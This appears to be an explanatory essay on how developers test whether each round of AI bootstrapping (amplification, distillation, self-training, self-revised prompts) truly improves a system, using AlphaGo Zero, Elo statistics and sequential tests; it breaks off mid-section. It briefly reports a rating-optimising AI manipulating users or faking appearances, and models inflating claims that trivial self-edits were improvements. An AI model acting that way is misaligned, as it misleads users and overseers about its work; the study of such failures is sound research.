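# Checking That Each Bootstrapping Step Makes an AI System More Competent When There Is No Game to Win

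## What a bootstrapping step is and how games check one

Training an AI system requires a signal of how well it is doing, such as a correct label, the result of a game or a person's rating. For some tasks, nobody can readily supply one. Few people could confidently judge an economic policy or a transit network design by looking at it, and the consequences take years to appear. In one family of proposals for overseeing advanced AI, developers therefore build a strong system in rounds. They use the current version many times, with more computation, tools or human help, to get better answers than a single use gives. They then train a new version to produce those answers directly, and repeat the process with that version.

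One such round is a bootstrapping step. The version in use before the step is the predecessor, and the new version that may replace it is the candidate. Developers need to know whether the candidate is more competent, because later rounds build on it. In a board game, they can have the two versions play each other. Writing and advice have no final score, so a judge, either a person or a model, has to pick the better of two outputs. Games are still the usual starting point for thinking about this harder case.

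### Amplification and distillation

Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) illustrates the first half of a step with a question-answering system called A. Asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, A replies that it does not know. A person with twenty seconds and free use of A can do better. The person first asks A how to measure solubility, and A answers that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. With two more questions, the person learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

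Christiano writes A⁺ for the whole arrangement of person, time limit and repeated calls to A. The answer of A⁺ is whatever the person has come up with when time runs out. The example uses a limit of twenty seconds for simplicity, but he suggests that eight hours might be realistic. Going from A to A⁺ is called amplification. He earlier called it "bootstrapping", but dropped the word because people use it for too many other things. Amplification changes nothing inside A, and A⁺ takes far more resources to run than A. Christiano also formally defines "better", but the example needs only the everyday sense, in which a correct answer is better than none.

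The second half of a step, distillation, reduces the time and computation each answer takes. Developers collect many questions and the amplified system's answers, then train a fast model to reproduce those answers in one go. The new model can then compare salt and sugar without help. In the next round it replaces A, and the person can use the same twenty seconds on a harder problem, such as how to separate a mixture of the two, in which relative solubility is only one part.

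Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a working training procedure with four processes running side by side:

1. A human expert answers sampled questions by posing subquestions to the current model, and the system records every decision the expert makes.
2. A second model learns to imitate those decisions, that is, which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies.
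3. The imitation of the expert, working with the current model, answers many more questions than the human could.
4. The current model trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only the simple answers the expert can find without its help. Once the model has learned those, the expert can combine them into slightly better answers, which the model then learns.

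One of their test tasks is to find where an item ends up after many applications of a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to an item in the same set, with no two sent to the same place. To find an item's place after eight applications, the amplified system queries the model for where the item lands after four, and then for where *that* item lands after four more. If the model is reliable for four applications, the amplified system is reliable for eight. Distillation trains the model to give the answer for eight in a single step, and the next round reaches sixteen. Christiano and his co-authors used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human expert, and they say that such experiments don't show whether people can break real tasks into parts.

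### Gain, loss and net result

A claim that a step "improved the system" can refer to three different comparisons. Comparing the amplified system with the predecessor measures the gain from extra time, copies and help. Comparing the distilled candidate with the amplified system measures what training lost. Only comparing the candidate with the predecessor gives the net result, which is what matters when deciding whether to replace the predecessor.

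Suppose a predecessor answers 60% of questions correctly and its amplified form 75%. If the candidate reaches 70%, the gain from amplification is 15 points, the loss in training is 5 and the net result is 10. If the candidate reaches only 55%, the step has made the system worse, even though the candidate was trained on better answers than its predecessor could give. Showing that people with AI help outperform the AI alone therefore doesn't establish that the step improved the system. Neither does showing that a model reproduces its training answers faithfully, since those answers may have been no better than the predecessor's.

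The loss is normal. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues found that the trained model was always less accurate than the amplified system, because it was learning to imitate that system. They also found a smaller drop in accuracy from one level of difficulty to the next. The amplified system needs several correct replies from the model to answer one harder question, so it scored slightly lower on the harder questions than the model did on the easier ones. If two replies are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time.

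Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, explained why the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the method's best-known success, improved. Search added more strength than the program lost in retraining, which only approximates what the search found.

### AlphaGo Zero as the model case

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned the game starting from random play, with no human games to copy. The program's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Used alone, the network picks a move without looking ahead.

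The program amplifies this network with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of possible continuations, following lines that the network rates highly or that the search has explored little, and evaluates the positions it reaches. The moves that the simulations visit most often are usually much stronger than the network's first choice. Training then distills the search into the network by bringing the network's immediate move probabilities closer to those the search produced, and its estimate of the winner closer to the player who actually won. Christiano (2019) drew this parallel with amplification and distillation in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, and presented the program as a proof of concept for his own proposal.

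DeepMind also put an acceptance test into the loop, a rule that decides whether a candidate replaces its predecessor. After every 1,000 training steps, the system saved a copy of the network and played it against the best version so far in a 400-game match. If the copy won more than 55% of the games, it became the new best player, generated the next games for training (25,000 in each iteration) and served as the opponent for later candidates. Silver and colleagues write that they used this margin "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

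Both sides played these games with the full search, so the match compared the amplified candidate with the amplified predecessor rather than the bare networks. This was the right choice for DeepMind's purpose because the winner would be used with search to generate training games.

If two players are equally strong, the share of wins in 400 independent games has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The 55% threshold is two standard errors above an even score, so a candidate equal to its predecessor passes by luck about 2% of the time. This is the rate of false acceptance, in which a candidate that is no better replaces its predecessor. A candidate whose true chance of winning each game is 55% passes only about half the time, because its expected score equals the threshold. Real games may be less independent than the formula assumes, because both players always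 chose the move their search had visited most. Random rotations and reflections of the board inside the search added some variety, though.

The three-day run had 700,000 training steps and therefore about 700 candidates. If every one had only equalled the current best player, around 14 would have been promoted by chance. In Go these promotions do almost no harm, because an equal player generates equally good training games. Wrongly rejecting a candidate also does little harm. Training continued from the latest network whether or not it had passed, so a small improvement that failed the test once could grow and pass later.

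### Win rates and ratings

The share of comparisons in which one system beats another, or in which a judge prefers it, is its win rate. A win rate always belongs to a particular pair of opponents. To place many systems on one scale, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a single strength number and derives every win probability from the difference between two such numbers. If the strengths are a and b, then

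P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal strengths give one half, and the probability approaches one as A pulls ahead. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same model on a different scale, on which 400 points mean ten-to-one odds:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A win rate p corresponds to an Elo rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so AlphaGo Zero's 55% threshold is about 35 points. The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, but it also states that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning. That is consistent with base 10, which gives 76%, but not with e, which gives 62%.

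A single rating per player cannot fully describe results in games with cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and how well it describes real matches has to be tested. Ratings described results among DeepMind's own Go programs reasonably well. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero earned a rating of 5,185 and an earlier program, AlphaGo Master, earned 4,858. This 327-point difference implies that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of games between them. In a separate 100-game match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games.

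The same tournament included the bare network of AlphaGo Zero, which played without any search and was rated 3,055. Search therefore added 2,130 points to the finished program's rating, equivalent to odds of roughly 200,000 to one. Those odds are a rough figure, because the rating model infers them from results against opponents of intermediate strength. The 40-day run that produced this network had about 3,100 checkpoints, so the average change from one to the next can have been no more than a few points. Even allowing for the shorter search during training, nearly all of what search added in any one round was lost in distillation, and the program became strong by accumulating the small gains that remained.

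### Why AlphaZero could drop the test

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, and it had no acceptance test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the differences from AlphaGo Zero. Training updates one network continually, and the latest version always generates the games. The full account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), repeats the description without arguing for the change.

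The acceptance test protected the quality of the training data. A plausible reason it could be removed is that the rules of the game still kept the data accurate. If an update weakens the network, the next games will be worse, but the rules still determine correctly who won each of them. Mennen describes how training then corrects the network. A network that overrates some bad positions at first leads the search towards them. The play that follows turns out worse than predicted, and training lowers the mistaken estimates.

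The results are consistent with this. Silver and colleagues report similar performance in all independent training runs, so the program did not depend on a lucky sequence of unchecked updates. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, rather than the stronger one trained for 40 days. That score is a lead of about 78 Elo points. An earlier match of 100 games ended 60 to 40, which is compatible with anything from near equality to a lead of about 140 points. Neither match isolates the effect of dropping the test, because the programs also differed in other ways, such as whether training used rotated and reflected copies of each position. DeepMind dropped the test only from the training loop, and still measured progress with evaluation games and against outside opponents.

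Other developers also used a test but chose different thresholds. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, required a candidate for his program KataGo to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a study of another Go program, required at least 55% of 400 games, nearly the same as DeepMind's threshold. The table compares the thresholds of AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, using the binomial distribution and assuming independent games.

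| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | Chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's test (more than 220 wins in 400) | Chance of passing KataGo's test (at least 100 wins in 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | +14 | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | over 99% |

Wu's rule accepts small improvements quickly, but it also accepts a slightly weaker candidate nearly a third of the time. It filters out serious setbacks. DeepMind's rule almost never accepts a weaker player, but it rejects most small improvements on the first attempt. The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake does, and in Go the next few thousand games usually correct one.

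### What the game supplies

First, a game provides a score that players can't raise with moves that only look impressive, because a short program counts the board. In a comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so there is a usable signal from the start. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

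To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that its network estimated were clearly lost, so a fallible estimate replaced the final count in those games. To check the estimate, DeepMind had the program play 10% of games to the end regardless, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won. DeepMind could check the program's judgement this way because finishing a game always gave the true result.

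A Go program exists to win, and a match counts wins, so the result measures the goal itself. Even small departures from the goal need watching. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) trained a network to maximise its score, which is close to winning but not identical, and therefore based promotion on games won. Most useful tasks offer only a stand-in for the goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and normally goes along with real benefit. A system that optimises it hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

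Finally, games are quick to repeat, so developers can play more of them when a result is in doubt. At AlphaGo Zero's 0.4 seconds per move, a game of 250 moves takes less than two minutes. Testing all 700 candidates of the short run would take 280,000 games, far fewer than the 4.9 million that the program played for training.

These conditions also hold in formal mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a proof. The program AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in this setting, and *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* attributes its ability to learning "at scale from grounded experience". At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

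Writing and advice have no such referee. A judge comparing two essays or two recommendations reacts to what is on the page, and may prefer the more confident, longer or more polished one even when its substance is no better. Relying on a judge's approval may also limit progress. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that an agent whose reward depends on an expert's prior opinion of its actions cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues.

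For advice, the result people care about is usually out of reach too. In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, developers could in principle train on the long-term health of real transit systems, but each new data point would arrive ten years late. Writing is a mixed case. When a text is meant to please its reader, the reader's preference is close to the goal itself, but a preference for one medical leaflet over another is only a clue to whether patients will understand what to do.

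Without a game, comparisons can still be repeated many times, because one model can write thousands of answers in an afternoon and another can compare them. But repetition reduces only random error, not the judge's bias. Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as its predecessor but writes longer answers, and the judge's bias toward length gives it a win rate of 57%. With 400 comparisons and DeepMind's threshold, it passes about 78% of the time, whereas a Go player equal to its predecessor would pass 2% of the time. With 4,000 comparisons, the candidate passes more than 99% of the time.

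## The view that a step improves by the way it is built

Some proposals rely less on the judge and more on the design of the step, because repeating a comparison does not reduce a judge's bias. If the amplified system is bound to do at least as well as its predecessor, and training keeps most of the gain, developers have reason to expect progress before anyone compares outputs.

In *Capability amplification*, Christiano's amplified system is a person who can consult the predecessor, A. A takes one second to respond and the person has a day, so the person could consult A tens of thousands of times even without running copies in parallel. The person could just pass on A's first answer, so the amplified system can do whatever A did. It can also ask A for a hint before answering, send parts of the question to separate copies, or run a program. Christiano sees two advantages over building a good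 AI from scratch. Developers start from a system only slightly weaker than the one they want, and they can spend far more time and computation than that system used.

Copies of a system don't have to work together efficiently to be useful. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, their answers are still worth training on. They add that copies are easier to organise than people, because copies can work one after another and nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite those problems.

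The weak point is the choice between A's answer and a new one. If the person always passed on A's answer, the system would get no worse, but it would not improve either. To improve on A, the person must sometimes replace its answer, and any replacement may be a mistake. A person who corrects 30 wrong answers but spoils 40 right ones has made the system worse, even with all day to work. The guarantee therefore depends on the person correctly judging which answer is better often enough.

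### What "at least as good" demands

Christiano defines a policy as a rule that gives an output for every input. He writes A ⪰ B when policy A would leave us no less happy than policy B would, whichever realistic situation came up. This definition doesn't provide a way to check whether A ⪰ B, because someone still has to find out how happy "we" are. It is also very demanding, since it covers every such situation.

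Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed in a comment on the post that ⪰ looks like a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a candidate gives better tax advice than its predecessor but writes worse letters of condolence. Neither version is then at least as good as the other, so the definition can't be used to judge the step. This outcome is likely when there are many kinds of task. If a candidate has a 1% chance of getting worse at each of 100 kinds of task, and the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting worse at one or more of them. Using a partial order also assumes that people's preferences are never circular.

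Another commenter, Hoagy, proposed comparing average happiness over the situations we expect to arise, and called this "clearly much weaker". Averages make any two versions comparable, but they let gains on common tasks offset losses on rare ones. If 95% of requests are routine letters and 5% are questions about medicine doses, a candidate that improves from 70 to 75 on letters but drops from 90 to 40 on doses still raises the average from 71 to 73.25. Averaging also requires a number for each outcome and a forecast of the mix of requests, which may change as people trust a stronger system with harder questions.

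### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano uses the ordering to ask how far repeated amplification could go. He takes a class of policies that developers can run cheaply, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can implement. With A⁺ for the amplified form of A, a policy C in this class is reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C.
- Some policy B in the class is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

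The starting point is the trivial policy, which always returns nothing. Amplifying it gives a person working without AI help. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from this starting point.

The condition A⁺ ⪰ C places only an upper limit on C, since it requires just that the amplified system be good enough to teach C. A candidate worse than A can easily meet it. Reachability therefore describes what a series of steps could produce, but doesn't confirm that any one step was an improvement. Christiano also words the condition as each policy being "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. Shah objected that, in a partial order, this wording allows policies that can't be ranked against the amplified system. He preferred to say that the amplification must be at least as good as the next policy.

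Requiring every version to beat the last would supply the missing guarantee that competence doesn't fall, but it might also reject versions that would have led to better ones. Chris Leong pointed out in another comment that a worse policy may be a better basis for amplification than a stronger one. For example, a system that answers fewer questions but admits when it doesn't know could be more useful to someone combining its replies.

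If amplification cannot reach some policies, there is an obstruction. An obstruction divides the class of policies into a lower and an upper part, and amplification never raises a policy in the lower part to the level of any policy in the upper part. Christiano gives an artificial example in which a person's brain holds a random yes-or-no answer for every sequence of bits, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the person the sequence, one bit per second. If amplification lasts N seconds, nobody can learn the answer for a sequence of N + 1 bits, however many copies work on it. He thinks this would matter most if the hidden information were about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions.

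### Five tasks with answer keys

The 2018 experiments tried the procedure on five tasks. Besides the permutation task, the model had to:

- work out a variable defined through a series of assignments
- add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern
- find the distance between two points in a network
- find the label belonging to a point's group.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification solved the tasks with at most a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm that broke questions into parts.

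OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes these as toy tasks with direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". The aim was only to match ordinary training while using less information. Training didn't use the answer keys, but the researchers needed them to find out whether it had worked. The procedure was also built on correct rules for breaking up questions, and the algorithm received the right answer whenever it asked for a basic fact, such as where one application of a permutation sends an item.

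The training loop included one check that needed no answer key. It moved on to harder questions once the model matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers. This check measures how well distillation worked, so a model that copied the amplified system's mistakes would pass. Developers could still run such a check for writing or advice, but they would have no answer key like the one that showed this procedure was working.

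### Judging arguments one step at a time

These experiments left open whether people can do the work of the hand-coded algorithm. Christiano had suggested studying a closely related problem, how to evaluate experts' arguments quickly, and Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran an experiment on it with human participants. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. Some claims were true and some were false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Without reading the review, each judge looked at a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the step was to hold.

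Ought built 51 of these argument trees and analysed 2,722 judgments in all. In 49 of the trees, every step had at least four judgments. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in the claim's tree passed.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
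| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the arguments seem to have helped. But the table overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the results, and did so separately for each row. Under three other rules, accuracy on the deepest trees was 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Adding subclaims led to only one more correct acceptance and one fewer false acceptance, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two kinds of tree differ significantly.

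Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim said that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details across the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quotation proved it. A judge could therefore reasonably accept the quotations even though the argument as a whole was wrong.

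### Work that no copy understands

Christiano's own hardest example is similar. In it, amplification uses people who have never encountered calculus and who work for one day each, and their task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Nobody can learn the subject in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people, none of whom understands the theory individually. Together they would still have to explain it correctly. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

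Further rounds don't remove the difficulty. The first amplified system is a person working alone, and the second is a person who can consult the first system. Each later version adds another layer of consultation, so it is equivalent to some very large arrangement of people who each work for one day. If no such arrangement can write the book, no number of rounds will produce a system that can. Developers who start with a model trained on physics textbooks avoid this case, but the same question arises for any subject that neither the model nor its helpers understand.

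A sound argument about the amplified system does not account for the loss in distillation. As *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* notes, a round is useful only if amplification adds more than distillation loses. Under Christiano's ordering, the loss must be no greater than the gain for every kind of task, not just on average.

### The generation-verification gap

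Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain by checking its own work. In their setting, a model writes several answers to each question, scores them and trains on the ones it scored highly. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that comes from the filtering alone:

gap = (average quality of the answers kept) − (average quality of all the answers).

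In their example, the model writes five answers to a question about how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. Three are correct, so its accuracy is 60%. When it checks the answers, it keeps two correct ones and a wrong one, and discards the other correct one. The answers it keeps are 66.7% accurate, so the gap between the two accuracies is 6.7 percentage points. If training loses at most ε, the new model improves on the old by at least the gap minus ε.

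The gap measures the weak point in the argument from construction, which is that having many answers to choose from helps only if the checker's scores match real quality. Song and colleagues tested different pairings of Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics problems. When the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, checked the answers of the smallest, with half a billion, the answers it kept were 24.9 points more accurate. When the largest model checked its own answers, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. When the smallest model checked the largest one's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Extra time and extra answers can therefore make a strong system worse if a weak checker selects the answers.

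A model may also fail to gain from checking its own answers even when checking is easier in principle than answering. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest models gained from checking their solutions. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, which solved 8.8% of small puzzles, the gap was 17 points. On trivia questions, every model's gap was below one point, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check an answer that depends on it.

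The gains shrank quickly with repetition. On the mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Some of the apparent progress was also misleading, since two models improved by more than the gap could explain after the first round because they had learned to put their answers in the format the test required.

These limits apply to a model that filters its own answers without receiving new information. A person who supplies facts, uses tools or breaks a problem into parts can add something the model lacks, so a gap near zero doesn't show that amplification in general has stopped working. Calculating the gap also requires knowing which answers are right. For essays or advice, developers would need a trustworthy measure of quality before they could tell whether the model's own checking helped.

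### Self-training with a perfect checker

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested self-training with a checker that makes no mistakes and without a stronger model's help. The task was to write short programs that transform strings of text. A model with four billion parameters was given two examples of a transformation and wrote programs to reproduce it. An exact interpreter ran each program on further examples, and the model trained on the programs that worked.

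Strozzi measured performance with pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. After two rounds of self-training, the comparison with the original model depended on k:

| Tasks and attempts | Original model | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
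| Harder tasks, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the original model also outperformed the trained model from each of four training runs. Self-training had made some solutions more frequent and rarer ones even less frequent. "Amplifies" in Strozzi's title refers to this effect, in which a model more often does what it could already do. Gains shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones. The gains did not compound, which would have required them to accelerate or to go beyond what the original model could reach with many attempts.

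The result supports Leong's warning. Taking 64 attempts and keeping one that works is a simple form of amplification, and with it the original model beats its successor. The step would have passed a test with eight attempts. Strozzi studied one small model in one domain for two rounds. He notes that an exact checker can reward only programs the model already writes, so other ways of training might expand the range of programs it can write.

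### Self-training without an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model improves without a perfect checker. They used puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, in which the solver has to work out which people are which. A model wrote solutions, judged them itself and was trained to prefer those it had judged correct. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with correct labels. Google's Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters started at 31.0% accuracy. One round of training on its own judgments raised this to 40.7%, compared with 46.6% with correct labels. Two rounds of increasing difficulty raised it to 44.8%, compared with 53.3% with correct labels.

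The outcome depended heavily on model size. The one-billion-parameter version started at 7.8% and got worse in most settings, falling to 5.6% in one. The 12-billion-parameter version, which also revised its solutions using its own feedback, rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached with correct labels. This result is the best support here for the view that a good design can replace outside supervision, but it comes from puzzles with a single right answer, where a capable model can check a solution against the statements.

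The four-billion-parameter model gained much less when it was trained on a broader set of questions, including proofs and others whose answers can't be checked automatically. It improved by 1.6 points on one set of mathematics problems and 2.9 on another, and fell by 0.2 on a third. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, but say they can't separate this from the effect of changing the questions. They also found that self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt but left pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, largely unchanged, so it mostly made existing abilities more dependable.

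### Models that revise their own instructions

A bootstrapping step can also change a model's written instructions without changing its parameters. In *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026), models wrote a prompt for another model, looked at that model's results and revised the prompt. The revisions raised the second model's scores by less than three points on every benchmark, except that one small model's first prompts on a planning test were weak enough for revision to add about nine. Programs marked the answers, and the revising model saw which ones were wrong.

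In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave models no such marks. Six models released between 2024 and late 2025 each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model could rewrite this prompt, test the new version in conversations it devised, and then adopt it or stop. In some runs, the only instruction was to create a better version of itself.

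In one of these runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o was still making changes after 101 versions. It described the fiftieth as a "significant improvement" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. The new prompt had the same eight sections as the old one, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded", "Adaptive" to "Dynamic" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". xAI's Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

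Stroganov then checked whether such changes had improved the models' answers. For a sample of changes, each model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers in both orders, without labels showing which prompt had produced each. A preference counted only if it was the same in both orders. GPT-4o gave no such preference in 20 comparisons, so as a judge it could not tell the answers apart, although a more discerning judge might have. For the later model GPT-5.1, the old prompt won eight times and the new one three times, with seven undecided. A fair coin would split 11 decisions at least that unevenly about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of decline, but it does not support the model's assessment that it was improving.

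Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with seven wins for the new prompt and one for the old. It also discarded 72% of its drafts across all its runs, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. But most of its wins came from the first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made only six later changes between them, and the verdicts split evenly between better, worse and indistinguishable. Across the five models in the audit, a self-written first prompt beat an empty one in 9 of 16 comparisons.

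## The view that head-to-head tests against the predecessor can certify a step

Since models are poor judges of their own changes, many researchers prefer to test the new version against the old one, as DeepMind did in Go. Developers run both on the same prompts, count how often each does better, and replace the predecessor only when the candidate's lead is too large to put down to luck. They don't need a theory of why the step should work, and they can use the same test whether the step changed the model's parameters, its instructions or its tools.

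Much of the recent work on such tests concerns self-improving agents, in which a language model repeatedly edits its own instructions or tools. Most of these agents keep any edit that raises their score on a small test set. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares this rule to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whichever reach significance. Some of the kept edits will have scored higher only by chance.

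### The null hypothesis and paired comparisons

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the candidate is no better than its predecessor, which developers keep unless the evidence against it is strong. If the null hypothesis is true, the candidate wins, on average, at most half of the prompts where one version does better than the other. Developers calculate the probability that luck alone would give such a candidate a lead at least as large as the one they observed. If that probability is below a chosen level, usually 5%, they reject the null hypothesis and accept the candidate.

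Both versions should answer the same prompts, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose each version gets about 70% of questions right, and developers give each version its own random set of 400. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, partly because one version may happen to get easier questions. If both versions answer the same 400 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of those, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. In general it is

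√((q − Δ²) / n),

where n is the number of shared questions, q is the share on which exactly one version is right, and Δ is the true difference in accuracy. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. A paired test therefore discards them and counts wins among the rest, the deciding prompts.

### How many comparisons a test needs

The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how much better the candidate is than its predecessor. The table is for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so a candidate with the stated win rate passes four times out of five.

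| Candidate's true win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 52% | about 3,900 |

The figures come from the usual approximation

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²,

where p is the true win rate. Halving the candidate's lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Ties don't count towards it. If exactly one version succeeds on 10% of prompts, and the candidate wins 60% of those, it is 2 points more accurate overall, and developers need about 1,500 prompts to collect 150 deciding ones.

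Testing many candidates makes a false acceptance more likely. A useless candidate passes a 5% test one time in twenty, so among ten useless candidates the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Testing each at 0.5% instead reduces this to about 5%, but detecting a real improvement then takes more comparisons, about 1,170 instead of 620 for a candidate with a true win rate of 55%.

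A thousand comparisons are feasible when each one is a short answer, but not when each one is a research project. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an "ignition test" of whether an improved agent is better than its predecessor at driving further rounds of improvement. Each observation in this test is a run of 50 steps. With three runs per agent, the predecessor's runs ended slightly higher on average, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Even if all three of the improved agent's runs had beaten all three of the predecessor's, two equal agents would produce that ordering 5% of the time.

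### Evidence that developers may check at any time

Developers rarely know in advance how much better a candidate is, so they can't choose the right number of comparisons. With an ordinary test, it is a mistake to keep comparing until the answer seems clear, because each extra look gives a candidate another chance to pass by luck. A developer who checks after each comparison and stops as soon as the result passes the 5% level will accept far more than 5% of candidates that are no better than their predecessor.

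An e-value is a measure of evidence that allows such checking. Shawn's acceptance test, called PACE, treats the comparison as a series of bets:

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Run both versions on the next prompt. If both succeed or both fail, move on.
3. Stake half the current wealth on the candidate. If the candidate won, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If the predecessor won, multiply it by 0.5.
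4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the prompts run out first.

The wealth at any moment is the e-value. If the two versions are equally good, each bet is fair, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the candidate is worse, the bets lose money on average. In either case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20. This limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so developers may check the wealth after every prompt and stop when they like.

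Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but fifteen wins and five losses leave a wealth of only 13.7. One loss cancels about 1.7 wins at this stake, so a candidate must win more than 63% of deciding prompts for its wealth to grow steadily. If it wins 60%, its wealth will usually shrink. With a stake of one fifth, the 60% candidate's wealth grows by about 2% per deciding prompt and reaches 20 after about 150 deciding prompts on average. Because smaller improvements need smaller stakes, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide the starting wealth among several stakes, so that developers don't have to guess the size of the improvement.

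### Limiting errors in each decision

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each candidate. Shawn tried it on small Qwen2.5 models that solved grade-school math problems, while another model proposed one edit to their instructions per round. The acceptance rule used the same 40 problems in every round, and Shawn checked its decisions on 120 others.

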